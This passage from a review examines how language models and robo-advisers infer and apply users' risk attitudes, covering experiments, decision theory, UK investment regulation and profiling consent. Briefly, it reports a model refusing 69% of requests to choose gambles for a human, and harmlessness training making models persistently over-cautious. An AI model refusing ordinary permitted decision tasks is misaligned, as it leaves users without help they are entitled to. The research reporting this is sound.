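Clatterbuck and colleagues did not test their prediction, and no published trial appears to compare bands with individual estimates. The nearest evidence is on how well each predicts what people hold, and neither predicts much. Kimball and colleagues found that sorting people into four categories by their answers raised the explained variation in shareholdings from 17.0% to 17.2%, and that people in the second most cautious category held less in shares than those in the most cautious one. Ameriks and colleagues found that carefully corrected estimates explained 1.9% of the variation, compared with 1.3% for raw answers.

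A recommender could easily run the missing trial by randomly assigning users to a banded agent, an agent with an individually estimated γ, or the default agent, then counting how often each group overrode the recommendations. The default group matters most because personalised caution of either kind may not improve much on a sensible default, given that Garagnani's fitted parameters beat an assumption of risk neutrality by only a few points.

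## How language models infer and apply a user's risk attitude

The robo-advisers in earlier sections store the client's risk attitude as a number and put it into a formula. A general chatbot usually has no such number. Its information about the user's risk attitude is either text in its prompt or a change in its trained weights, and it uses that information directly to recommend a flight or a portfolio.

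A user's risk attitude can reach the model in five ways. The user or developer can state it as an instruction, such as "be risk averse". An app can pass on the user's answer to a questionnaire. The model can pick up hints in conversation, such as a traveller saying she hates running for connections. The app can add stored records, such as past bookings or last year's questionnaire answer. And a developer can fine-tune the model, training it further on examples of what a person prefers. None of these routes gives the developer a γ to inspect, so researchers mostly change one detail about the user and see how the advice changes.

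### Instructions and labels

Cho, Bae and Kim (2026), in *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, gave Charles Schwab's investor questionnaire to three models from 2024. They changed only the first line of the prompt and ran each version 100 times. The table shows the average score on the five risk questions, where a higher score means more willing to take risks.

| First line describes | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 70B |
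|---|---|---|---|
| an individual investor | 24.7 | 20.0 | 19.7 |
| a risk-averse person | 11.4 | 9.7 | 9.0 |
| a risk-seeking person | 39.0 | 34.0 | 38.5 |
| a person of below-average wealth | 13.2 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
| a person of above-average wealth | 29.6 | 31.0 | 30.8 |

The instruction clearly works, but a wealth label, which doesn't describe willingness to take risks, also changes the score. For Gemini, changing wealth from below-average to above-average raised the score almost as much as changing "risk-averse" to "risk-seeking". The wealth label even changed the answers to the question about willingness, so the models mixed up risk capacity with risk attitude. The risk label had side effects too. Gemini gave a risk-seeking person a much shorter investment horizon than anyone else, although a risk-seeking investor may well be saving for retirement.

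Language models are also better at answering a questionnaire in character than at choosing in character. *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Liu, Yang and Tam, 2025) tested Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on 400 invented people. Llama classified 94.5% of the women as risk averse, compared with 24.5% of the men. The models then played the same people in choices between gambles and sure amounts. Prospect theory parameters fitted to these choices hardly differed between men and women, or between age groups.

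Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, studied 50 models and found that training a model to be harmless, helpful and honest made it more risk averse, and that this caution persisted despite prompting. A developer who writes "be risk seeking" in a prompt should therefore test which choices the model makes. If the prompt instead states that the user would be equally happy with a coin toss for £100 or a sure £40, the model should choose the toss over a sure £35 but take a sure £45 over the toss.

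### The same client on two different days

Financial chatbots often get a user's risk attitude from a single questionnaire answer. In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) measured how the advice changes when that answer does. They took 800 real households from a US survey that asked the same people in 2007 and 2009 how much financial risk they would take, with four possible answers ranging from "not willing to take any financial risks" to "substantial" risks. In the full survey, 41% of people changed their answer. The researchers gave seven models each household's 2007 age, education, income and savings, once with the 2007 answer and once with the 2009 answer, and asked what share of the savings should be in stocks.

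The average change in the recommended share ranged from 10.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 5.5 to 16.3 for Mistral Large 4, with Claude Haiku 5.5, Grok 4.7, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol in between. Among households whose answer had changed, the average was 24 to 35 points. Repeating an identical prompt moved the advice by only 0.6 to 4.2 points, so randomness in the models explains little of the change.

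If one of two recommendations that differ by 30 points is right for a client with a γ of 5 and $20,000 in savings, following the other is as bad as losing about $115 a year. This estimate uses the same figures as the earlier portfolios.

The financial crisis did make some people more cautious between 2007 and 2009. But the advice moved just as much, by 11 to 18 points, when the researchers used two ratings that 171 people in Basel and Berlin gave about six months apart, with no crisis in between. Bakshi and colleagues calculated how far the advice would have moved if each model had adjusted the client's answer towards what their other details predict, with a larger adjustment for a less reliable answer. The actual movement was 2.4 to 3.3 times as large. This ratio depends on several assumptions, including how reliable the answer is. If its reliability were 0.8, higher than in any repeat test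 of a single question the researchers knew of, the ratio would fall to between 1.1 and 1.5.

Models seem to give stated risk tolerance more weight than people do. In a separate test on the 0–10 scale for financial risk, each extra point raised the recommended stock share by 5.3 to 7.8 percentage points, depending on the model, while households with similar finances held only 0.9 percentage points more in stocks. Households are slow to change their portfolios, so the models' larger adjustments may be partly good advice. At a score of zero, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no stocks for any of the 100 clients, whatever their age, wealth or investment horizon, which is harder to defend.

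Younger clients got the least stable advice. The recommended stock share moved by an average of 20 points for clients under 40 and 10 points for those 60 and over. This was partly because younger clients changed their answers more often and partly because the models cap older clients' stock share, which limits how far it can move.

### A warning or a question

Developers could try telling the model that a user's answer is noisy. Bakshi and colleagues added a note to the prompt saying that about four in ten people choose a different statement when asked again a couple of years later. The swing fell by 4 to 9 points for six models, and from 11.2 to 5.2 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, but it barely changed for GPT-6.1 Sol.

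The note also had a drawback. Clients who had said they would take no financial risk were now advised to hold 22% in stocks on average instead of 4%, while the advised share for the boldest clients fell by 6 to 8 points. Proper shrinkage would have moved each client towards what her own circumstances predict, but the models moved everyone towards a middling portfolio and gave more weight to age. An allocation of 22% may be an improvement for a client who ticked the wrong box, but it overrides the preference of one who meant her answer. The note gives the model no way to tell these two clients apart.

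In a scripted test with 200 of the households, the model saw the client's previous answer and a new answer one level away. The client was then asked, in fixed wording, whether the difference reflected a deliberate change, a misunderstanding or uncertainty. In one version she replied that she had misread the statements and her old answer still held, and in the other that she had changed her mind. For each reply, the table shows how far the recommended stock share was from the share recommended to a client who had never changed her answer, averaged over the seven models.

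| What the adviser does | Client had misread the question | Client had changed her mind |
|---|---|---|
| Advises at once | 33.5 points | 33.2 points |
| Advises at once, with the warning | 17.8 points | 17.5 points |
| Asks first | 1.9 points | 36.8 points |

The warning halves both the movement the client wants and the one they don't. The question removes nearly all of the unwanted movement while keeping the wanted one. Putting the question and reply into a single prompt worked almost as well, so most of the benefit comes from the information rather than the conversation.

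This is close to a best case, because the client replied clearly and the researchers supplied the question. A real client might say "I'm not sure" or defend whichever answer she gave last. The method also needs an earlier answer, which an app can easily store. If the app asked the extra question only when the new answer disagreed with the old one, most users would not have to answer it.

### Hints in conversation and demographic labels

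Many users never answer a questionnaire, so the model infers their risk attitude from whatever they mention when they ask a question in their own words. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) collected prompts from survey respondents and gave them to GPT-5.2, which recommended higher stock shares in response to men's prompts than women's. A gender label attached to otherwise identical prompts accounted for one-third of the gap, and differences in the prompts themselves accounted for two-thirds.

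According to Stanford GSB, the business school where one of the researchers works, women more often used words such as "family", "grocery" and "loan", and the advice then stressed safe assets and an emergency fund. Men more often used "portfolio", "equity" and "crypto", and got more aggressive advice. So deleting the user's sex from the prompt would remove only the smaller part of the gap in advice.

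Whether the larger part is a fault depends on what the words reveal. A woman who mentions a loan may have less room for losses, and then the safer advice suits her risk capacity. But a woman who mentions groceries while describing her budget has said nothing about risk. MIT Sloan reports that following the advice given to men, to people with more financial knowledge and to experienced AI users produced about 5% more simulated wealth near retirement. Stocks earn more on average, so a gap in average wealth alone doesn't show that anyone got the wrong advice for her attitude. It does show how much a few words can affect the outcome, even when the user didn't mean them as a statement about risk.

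Stored records can mislead in a similar way. *AI Financial Advice* also reports that GPT-5.2's recommended portfolios moved almost one-for-one with passive drift, the change in a portfolio when prices move and the owner does nothing. If rising prices lift a client's stock share from 60% to 66%, the model will tend to recommend about 66%, even though she has made no decision that shows she wants more risk.

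Language models can also score a client's risk appetite from their file. In *Evaluating AI for Finance*, Chawla, Bhutada and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,720 client profiles and scored each with a points formula that ranged from −14 to 28. The formula's inputs included age, debts, income, goals and investment knowledge, so it measures capacity to take risk at least as much as willingness. Models including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro then scored the same profiles.

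The models did well on aggressive clients, mostly landing within a point of the target, and badly on cautious ones. Against a target of −5 for the cautious group, GPT-4o averaged about 2, Claude about 3.5 and Gemini about 5. GPT-4o mini averaged almost 8, which the formula would classify as moderate. The target was a single value for the whole group, roughly the middle of its range, so the error would be smaller if most of the profiles were near the top of that range. Even so, a firm that used GPT-4o mini to sort its clients would probably give many cautious people a moderate portfolio.

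The same study varied the client's name, sex and country, none of which the formula uses. Chawla and colleagues stress the resulting bias, but it was small compared with the errors above. For GPT-4o's moderate clients, the widest gap between countries was 1.6 points, between China and Nigeria. The direction of the gender gap varied by country. For GPT-4o mini's cautious clients, men scored 0.57 points higher in the United States and women scored 0.47 points higher in Australia. The effect of sex on GPT-5.2's portfolio advice was more consistent, perhaps because that task left more unspecified.

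### What happens when the chatbot gets it wrong

These errors would matter less if users could spot advice that didn't fit them. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) tested this with 64 people recruited at a university. Each participant read a story about a fictional investor and then played that investor in a conversation with a chatbot built on Llama 3.1 8B. The chatbot asked questions to learn three preferences, such as whether the investor wanted steady companies or ones that rise and fall with the economy. The participant then discussed four stocks with the chatbot and ranked them.

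The chatbot identified 70% of the preferences, compared with 85% for a human expert. It nearly matched the expert on a growth investor and a conservative investor. On a risk-taking investor, it identified 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while the expert identified 89%. Some participants confused terms such as "growth stock" and "value stock", and the chatbot sometimes recorded preferences that nobody had stated, especially when participants hesitated or contradicted themselves.

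Takayanagi and colleagues compared each participant's ranking of the stocks with an expert's ranking for the same investor. The correlation was 0.11 when the chatbot ignored the investor's preferences, 0.48 when it used preferences it had mostly identified correctly, and −0.23 when it had got at least half of them wrong. In the last case, participants tended to rank less suitable stocks higher. The chatbot's errors may not explain the whole difference, because participants who misunderstood their investor's story would have both confused the chatbot and ranked the stocks badly.

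Participants didn't notice when the adviser ignored their preferences. They rated how well it understood their needs at 5.8 out of 7 when it ignored them and 5.7 when it used them. They were also more willing to use an extroverted chatbot than a conscientious one, although those who talked to the extroverted one gave rankings further from the expert's. The participants were playing a role with no money at stake, and real investors might look harder at advice about their own savings. But they could object only if they knew what suited them, and the people who most need an adviser often don't. Developers therefore can't use satisfaction ratings to check whether a system has understood its users' risk attitudes.

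### Training a model on risk attitudes

Instructions and hints leave the model itself unchanged. Liu and colleagues tried changing the model with a three-step method, because their models had made almost the same choices between gambles whether they were playing cautious or bold people.

The data came entirely from language models. Another model, Qwen2.5-72B, had written short life stories for 400 invented people, half of them men and half women. The model being trained labelled each person as risk seeking, risk neutral or risk averse. The researchers then paired each story with two statements from an existing collection, one matching the label and one not. For a person labelled risk seeking, the matching statement might be "It feels thrilling to place risky bets or gambles" and the other might express a preference for low-risk options.

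The third step was direct preference optimisation, a training method that raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. For each pair it minimises

−log σ( b × [ log(π(m)/π₀(m)) − log(π(n)/π₀(n)) ] )

where m is the matching statement and n the other, π is the probability that the model now gives a statement, π₀ is the probability it gave before training, σ is the logistic function and b is a constant. At the start π equals π₀, so the value is 0.69. If b is 1 and training doubles the probability of the matching statement and halves that of the other, the value falls to 0.22. Comparing with π₀ discourages the model from drifting further from its original behaviour than the examples require.

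To test the result, Liu and colleagues wrote descriptions of new people that openly stated their attitudes, had the models choose gambles for them, and fitted prospect theory to the choices again. Nearly all the parameters moved in the right direction, and scores on a general knowledge test stayed the same. Because the parameters are hard to judge on their own, the table converts their averages into the smallest prize for which each invented person would accept a coin toss in which she might lose $100.

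| Model | Person who is bold about gains and losses | Person who is cautious about both |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B before training | $38 | $36 |
| Llama 3 8B after training | $24 | $44 |
| OLMo 2 7B before training | $99 | $99 |
| OLMo 2 7B after training | $98 | $99 |

Before training, Llama gave the two people nearly the same attitude to risk. Training separated them, which is an improvement, but Llama's cautious accountant would still risk $100 to win $44, while a typical participant in Tversky and Kahneman's experiments would have required a possible win of about $274. Training barely affected OLMo. The November 2025 version of *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* limits its claim of improvement to the parameters for losses.

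A bigger problem is that no human made a choice at any stage. The model was trained on its own guesses about who is cautious, and those guesses were far more strongly correlated with sex than real attitudes are. In the German survey, men's and women's self-ratings overlapped heavily. A model trained on Llama's labels could easily learn to assume that women are cautious.

Replacing the labels with people's actual choices would fix this, but one user supplies too few choices to retrain a model. A developer could instead train one model on many people's choices, with each person's earlier choices included in the prompt, as Binz and colleagues did for Centaur. The model would learn how to use a person's earlier choices, so a new user would only have to supply their own.

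### The model's own leanings

When the prompt doesn't specify the user's risk attitude, the model falls back on its own tendencies. In Cho and colleagues' questionnaire, GPT-4o scored as moderately aggressive when asked to answer simply as an individual investor, while Gemini and Llama scored as moderate. Gemini gave nearly the same answers all 100 times, and GPT-4o's answers varied the most.

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, tested newer models on a wider range of tasks. In the basic task, a model chose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount that ranged from 5 to 15 in whole-token steps. A risk-neutral model would switch from the gamble to the sure amount between 9 and 10, giving a certainty equivalent of about 9.5. Successive full-size OpenAI models came closer to that value, with certainty equivalents of 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29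 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. They also answered more consistently when the researchers reworded the question or reversed the options.

Both changes probably occurred because newer models calculate the expected value and act on it. Older models could also calculate it, but they more often chose against it because of the story around the gamble. Two other language models reviewed the explanations given for the choices. Among choices that followed the expected value, the share of explanations that never mentioned the situation rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. Relying on expected value makes a model predictable, but the model may ignore details of the situation, such as a traveller's remark about a wedding.

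Not every new model behaves this way. When Mikaelson and colleagues told the models that the tokens were for a human, some became more cautious and some didn't:

| Model | Certainty equivalent for itself | Certainty equivalent for a human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.48 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 |
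| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 |

Kate, who values a coin toss for £100 at £40, would value this gamble at 8 tokens. So with no information about its user, Claude Opus 5 chooses much as Kate would, and GPT-5.6 Sol chooses as Nate would. If Kate and Nate told the models nothing about themselves, each would get suitable advice from one model and unsuitable advice from the other.

Opus 5 was also the least steady of four leading models. Its certainty equivalent shifted by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether the sure amounts appeared together or one at a time, while the other three models' did not change. The paper's text calls Opus 5 the most stable, but its figures show the reverse. Opus 5's successor, Opus 5.5, refused to answer 69% of the time when asked to choose tokens for a human, and reordering the options could greatly change its refusal rate.

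The models' risk attitudes also depend on the subject and the stakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were close to risk neutral in most realistic scenarios but strongly risk averse when choosing a fund for teachers' pensions. As the average payoff of a dollar gamble rose from $10 to $10 million, the share of that average that GPT-5.6 Sol would give up for a certain payoff rose from zero to about 8%, and Opus 5's share rose from about 5% to 15%. These shifts may come from human patterns in the training data or from later training that encouraged caution, but Mikaelson and colleagues do not determine which.

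Ouyang and colleagues' finding that training for harmlessness makes models more cautious is compatible with the trend towards risk neutrality, because a model's caution depends on more than one part of its training. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* separates a model's general level of caution from how sharply its decisions change as its estimate of the risk rises, and finds that models differ on both. A developer who corrects only the general level may still have a model that overreacts to danger or hardly reacts at all.

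When a user hasn't said how she feels about risk, a risk-neutral default works well if the stakes are small and the choice is one of many, because good and bad luck tend to cancel out. It works badly for a single trip that matters. If the two itineraries from earlier each have a 42% chance of the faster arrival, the steady one averages 15.2 hours and the variable one 15.0. A risk-neutral assistant would recommend the variable itinerary to everyone, even though it has a 58% chance of taking 20 hours and saves only 12 minutes on average. A cautious default makes the opposite mistake, recommending too little risk to a young saver who is able and happy to wait out a crash.

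A developer can measure these defaults before release by asking the model to choose between gambles without telling it anything about the user. The test should use the same subject and stakes as the product and state that the choice is for a human, since all three can change the result. When the user's attitude is known, Bakshi and colleagues recommend adjusting for any unreliable answer in ordinary code outside the prompt, where the developer can check the adjustment and explain it to the client.

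## Which attitude to serve and when to limit it

Adjusting a user's answer for unreliability assumes that the system should serve the attitude the answer is meant to measure. That is less clear when the evidence about her attitude conflicts for reasons other than noise. Ruth, for example, is 50, has £200,000 in savings and wants to retire safely at 65, which to her means having at least £300,000. Her questionnaire implies a γ of 7, but her trading account, which has been almost all in shares for ten years, implies a γ of 2.

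Suppose a safe account pays 1% a year above inflation, shares return 5 percentage points more with a volatility of 16%, and Ruth saves nothing further. The table shows what three portfolios would be worth when she is 65, in today's money.

| Portfolio | Held in shares | Chance of reaching £300,000 | Amount she has a one-in-ten chance of falling below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits her questionnaire | 28% | 36% | £226,000 |
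| In between | 60% | 63% | £211,000 |
| Fits her trading | 98% | 69% | £185,000 |

The safe account alone would give her about £232,000, so it is certain to miss her target. Her wish to retire safely therefore doesn't support her cautious questionnaire answers, though it seems to at first. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a similar conflict in savers who always choose the safe investment and so end up with much less to retire on.

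Ruth may want her adviser to follow her stated preferences because she knows that she trades impulsively. But people can be wrong about their own preferences, and it is easy to misjudge them when answering a questionnaire about imagined losses. Her trades involved real money and probably better predict what she would do next. They may also reflect overconfidence, and she may want an adviser because she doesn't want to keep investing this way.

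In principle, Ruth's deep preferences, the ones she would endorse on reflection, have the best claim to be served, because a portfolio is only a means to the life she wants. But deep preferences are hard to elicit, and Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude that developers who want to serve them would have to impose constraints that the system hasn't learned from the user. Those constraints could replace Ruth's idea of a good retirement with a firm's.

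The adviser can get a better idea of her reflective view by showing her the table. Her choice would still be a stated preference, but it would be about her own savings, and she would make it after seeing the consequences. If she picks the 60% portfolio, that is better evidence than either the questionnaire or the trades. This is worth ten minutes for a pension, but people won't do it for every flight, so an assistant also needs a standing rule about whose attitude to follow.

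### Copying the user or offering a product

Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two models for deciding which risk attitude a system should serve. A proxy agent acts for its user and copies the user's risk attitude, much as a personal assistant writes emails in an employer's name. An off-the-shelf tool is a product for getting good results. Its developer sets its risk attitude or limits the range, and the user picks a version, as savers pick one of Charles Schwab's three portfolios, none of which is all shares or all bonds. Developers can also combine the models, for instance by copying the user's attitude only within limits.

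Which risk attitude an assistant should serve depends partly on why the user is cautious. Suppose an adviser stakes a cautious client's savings on a reckless bet and wins. The client has lost nothing if her caution was only a strategy for having enough money, but the adviser has harmed her if she minds the exposure to risk itself. Thoma's *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) argues that in the second case, the usual reasons for deferring to a client's goals plausibly extend to her risk attitude, whereas in the first, an adviser with a different but reasonable attitude is still pursuing the client's own ends. Thoma adds that a cautious person might be happy for someone more daring to act for her. An assistant can therefore ask how much risk a user wants it to take for her, which may differ from how much she takes herself.

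Respect for autonomy is a reason for the system to act as the user's proxy and follow the user's own risk attitude. Even if caution is only a means to other ends, people may have a claim to choose their own means. Thoma points out that some habits carry no such claim, such as always taking the left-hand one of two identical lettuces. Risk attitudes seem to matter more, since people may regard caution or daring as part of their character.

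Trust is a reason to copy the user's risk attitude, but also a reason to use fixed settings. A cautious user is unlikely to trust an agent that takes large risks. But a tool with fixed settings can build a public record, such as the percentage of flights its users missed and the hours they spent in airports. American workplace pension plans have to show savers one-, five- and ten-year returns beside a market index. An agent fitted to one person has no comparable record, because nobody else has used it.

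Liability gives developers a reason to limit the risk attitudes their systems will serve. When an Air Canada chatbot promised a customer a refund that company policy didn't allow, a Canadian tribunal held the airline to the promise. Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that a developer who knows a product's risks and takes too few precautions is reckless, and one who never tests for them is negligent. They ask whether a developer could responsibly offer a financial agent so risk-seeking that it would put all of a user's money into lottery tickets.

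Asking the user to approve an action doesn't necessarily make the user responsible for it. In 2018, a self-driving Uber alerted its test driver 0.2 seconds before it hit and killed a pedestrian. Prosecutors charged only the driver, who had been looking at a screen. Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude that approval counts only if the user has the time and information to judge the action. An investment agent that gives Ruth five seconds to confirm a trade hasn't obtained her meaningful consent.

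The strongest reason for limits is harm to other people. A passenger who hates being late might be best served, by her own standards, by a car that drives 30 miles an hour over the speed limit, but her attitude gives her no right to impose that risk on pedestrians. Regulators or developers should therefore set the risk attitude that a car follows. Portfolios rarely endanger bystanders so directly, but Clatterbuck and colleagues worry that large numbers of bold agents could drive up prices and force cautious people to take more risk to keep up. For restaurants and most savings, a system can follow the user's own attitude within wide limits, because she bears most of the loss herself.

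### Caution when the attitude is unknown

Many users reveal nothing about their risk attitude. For such cases, the philosopher Lara Buchak proposed a rule in 2017 that someone choosing for another person should use that person's risk attitude if it is known, and otherwise the most cautious reasonable attitude. In her example, a carpool driver who finds the rear seatbelts broken needs the passengers' permission to set off anyway, but not to repair the belts first and arrive late.

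The portfolio formula gives the rule some support. Suppose a client's γ is equally likely to be 3, which makes her best holding in shares 65%, or 10, which makes it 20%. Holding 65% when her γ is 10 is as bad for her as losing £532 a year on £20,000, while holding 20% when it is 3 is as bad as losing £160. But the rule is more cautious than these figures justify. Averaged over the two possibilities, holding 20% costs her £80 a year, while holding 30%, the best holding for the average γ of 6.5, costs £61.

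Buchak could reply that averaging over possible clients already assumes risk neutrality about which client the adviser has. But Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that treating exposure to a loss as worse than missing a gain itself assumes strong risk aversion, and that a client whose adviser was too timid also has grounds for complaint. A default therefore partly reflects the developer's own attitude to risk.

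Critics have also questioned what justifies the rule. Buchak has defended it partly by arguing that choosing for a person resembles distributing benefits among her possible future selves, with priority for the worst off. Thoma objects that this argument would justify caution even when the person's attitude is known, a case in which Buchak's rule defers to that attitude. Thoma also describes an argument by Hecht that a gamble can be permissible if it offers someone a chance of reaching a minimally decent life. A riskier portfolio could offer that chance to a saver whose safest one guarantees poverty.

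Buchak applies the same reasoning to how societies should share benefits. *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* objects that this wider theory can recommend choices that go against the unanimous preferences of rational individuals. In a conference talk, Buchak (2026) has since outlined a single principle that covers both known and unknown attitudes.

Considering all users together can change which risk attitude a system should serve. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma (2022) imagines a rescue centre that can either save one person for certain or take a 50% chance of saving three. A human coordinator who faces this choice once could reasonably choose the certain rescue. A designer who programs the response to 100 independent emergencies would save exactly 100 people with the safe rule and 150 on average with the risky one. The risky rule has less than a 0.5%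 chance of saving fewer people than the safe one. Thoma argues that an agent acting for its designer or a regulator should therefore be risk neutral, while one acting for an individual should allow for that person's caution.

Thoma concludes that both options have drawbacks. Following individuals' risk attitudes almost certainly produces worse results in total, while maximizing the total means making choices that some individuals would reject. The second drawback is more serious for a recommender than for a rescue centre, because a traveller who misses a wedding gains nothing from a thousand others arriving early. The argument from large numbers also depends on outcomes being independent. Missed connections are roughly independent, but a market crash hits every client in the same week, so a robo-adviser with a million clients can't count on their losses averaging out.

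### What investment law requires

Investment law handles the conflict by setting two separate limits. The EU's MiFID II directive requires advisers to check both a client's risk tolerance and her ability to bear losses, and the British rules derived from it require the same. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation Best Interest requires brokers to consider a customer's risk tolerance, finances and time horizon.

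Suppose Ruth could not manage if her £200,000 savings fell below £150,000, so she can afford to lose 25%. The worst losses of Charles Schwab's conservative, moderate and aggressive portfolios would have left her with £172,000, £135,000 and £111,000. Only the conservative one stays within her capacity for loss, even if her trading record is bold. This limit matters less at 50, when she has time to recover, than at 64.

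The conservative portfolio also makes it unlikely that she will reach £300,000, and no estimate of her risk attitude can change that. An adviser should tell her that her target and her limit conflict, and that she could save more, retire later or accept a smaller pension.

These duties apply to firms that give advice as a business. Whether they also apply to a general chatbot depends on whether its answers count as advice, which people in Britain disputed throughout 2026. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) holds that users of general-purpose AI are not receiving regulated financial advice. Fatchett (2026), in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, argues that this conclusion deserves serious scrutiny. Stanciuc (2026), in *A senior FCA official says Britain should weigh regulating AI models directly*, reports that the FCA's Sheldon Mills called in July for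 a review of whether models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini need regulating because they shape decisions about money.

By October, the FCA had taken a milder course. It urged AI providers to make the limits of their chatbots' guidance clearer, and incorporated six recommendations from its review of AI in retail finance into existing work (EconoTimes, *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits*, 2026). Its head of consumer investments, Sara Woodroffe, said the FCA would not advocate a change in the law (Professional Adviser, *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI*, 2026). In November, the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms that develop or deploy AI agents in financial services.

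Under the FCA's position, Ruth could get the same portfolio from a robo-adviser and a chatbot, but only the robo-adviser would have to check that she could afford the losses. Chatbots often misjudge cautious clients, so the check would be most useful for them, even though the law doesn't require it. A chatbot developer could adopt the two-part test voluntarily by having the model ask what the user can afford to lose before it suggests any portfolio.

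### Consent to being profiled

Users can see what a robo-adviser's questionnaire measures, but a chatbot can infer their risk attitude from conversations about other things without their noticing. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, studied how people react to inferences drawn from their chats. They built a tool that reads a person's exported ChatGPT history, infers things the person never stated, and links each inference to the messages behind it. Eighteen regular users then judged 215 inferences about themselves.

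Participants were more curious than distressed, though most were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Some inferences seemed wrong or distorted. Others were accurate, but participants wanted them hidden or didn't think the system needed them. Participants were generally comfortable with the chatbot's provider using the inferences, but much less comfortable with advertisers and outside apps using them. The 18 participants already used ChatGPT regularly, so they were probably more relaxed about this than the general public, and they were judging personal inferences in general, not risk attitudes in particular.

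It matters who receives an inference about a user's risk attitude because the inference has commercial value. An assistant can use a label such as "enjoys risk" to choose flights, but a trading app could use the same label to find people who will bet too much. A user who accepts the first use hasn't agreed to the second. Some of the study's participants asked to correct or remove an inference, while others asked only to restrict who could use it. A travel assistant could offer both kinds of control by showing a line such as "You seem willing to pay about £30 to avoid a tight connection", with the bookings it is based on, a way to correct it and a setting that keeps it inside the app.

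### When advice changes the attitude

A system that advises someone for years may change the attitude it is trying to measure. Arslan and colleagues found that people rate their willingness to take risks by recalling risks they have taken. If an adviser has chosen most of those risks, a client's answer will partly reflect the adviser's choices. With booking records, the feedback loop makes the system misread a stable preference, but here the preference itself changes. There is little direct evidence that recommendations change risk attitudes in this way, but a simple calculation shows how hard such a change would be to notice.

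Suppose a client's risk aversion (γ) is 3 and her adviser's initial estimate is 5. Each year her attitude moves a tenth of the way towards the one her portfolio reflects, and the adviser moves its estimate halfway towards her latest answer. Her γ and the estimate converge at about 3.3. If the adviser also moves only a tenth of the way, they converge at 4, and the holding in shares that suits her falls from 65% to 49%. In both cases the adviser's predictions end up matching her answers, so it would pass the usual accuracy checks.

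Such a change isn't always bad. A nervous saver who lives through a market fall and a recovery may have learned that she can cope with losses, which would make her new attitude better informed. The change is more suspect when the adviser profits from it, as a broker paid per trade would if its clients grew bolder. To make the change visible, a firm can keep the answers each client gave before receiving any advice and show them to her every few years beside her current portfolio. It can also compare her with similar clients who received no recommendations, to help separate the effect of its advice from that of market-wide shifts.
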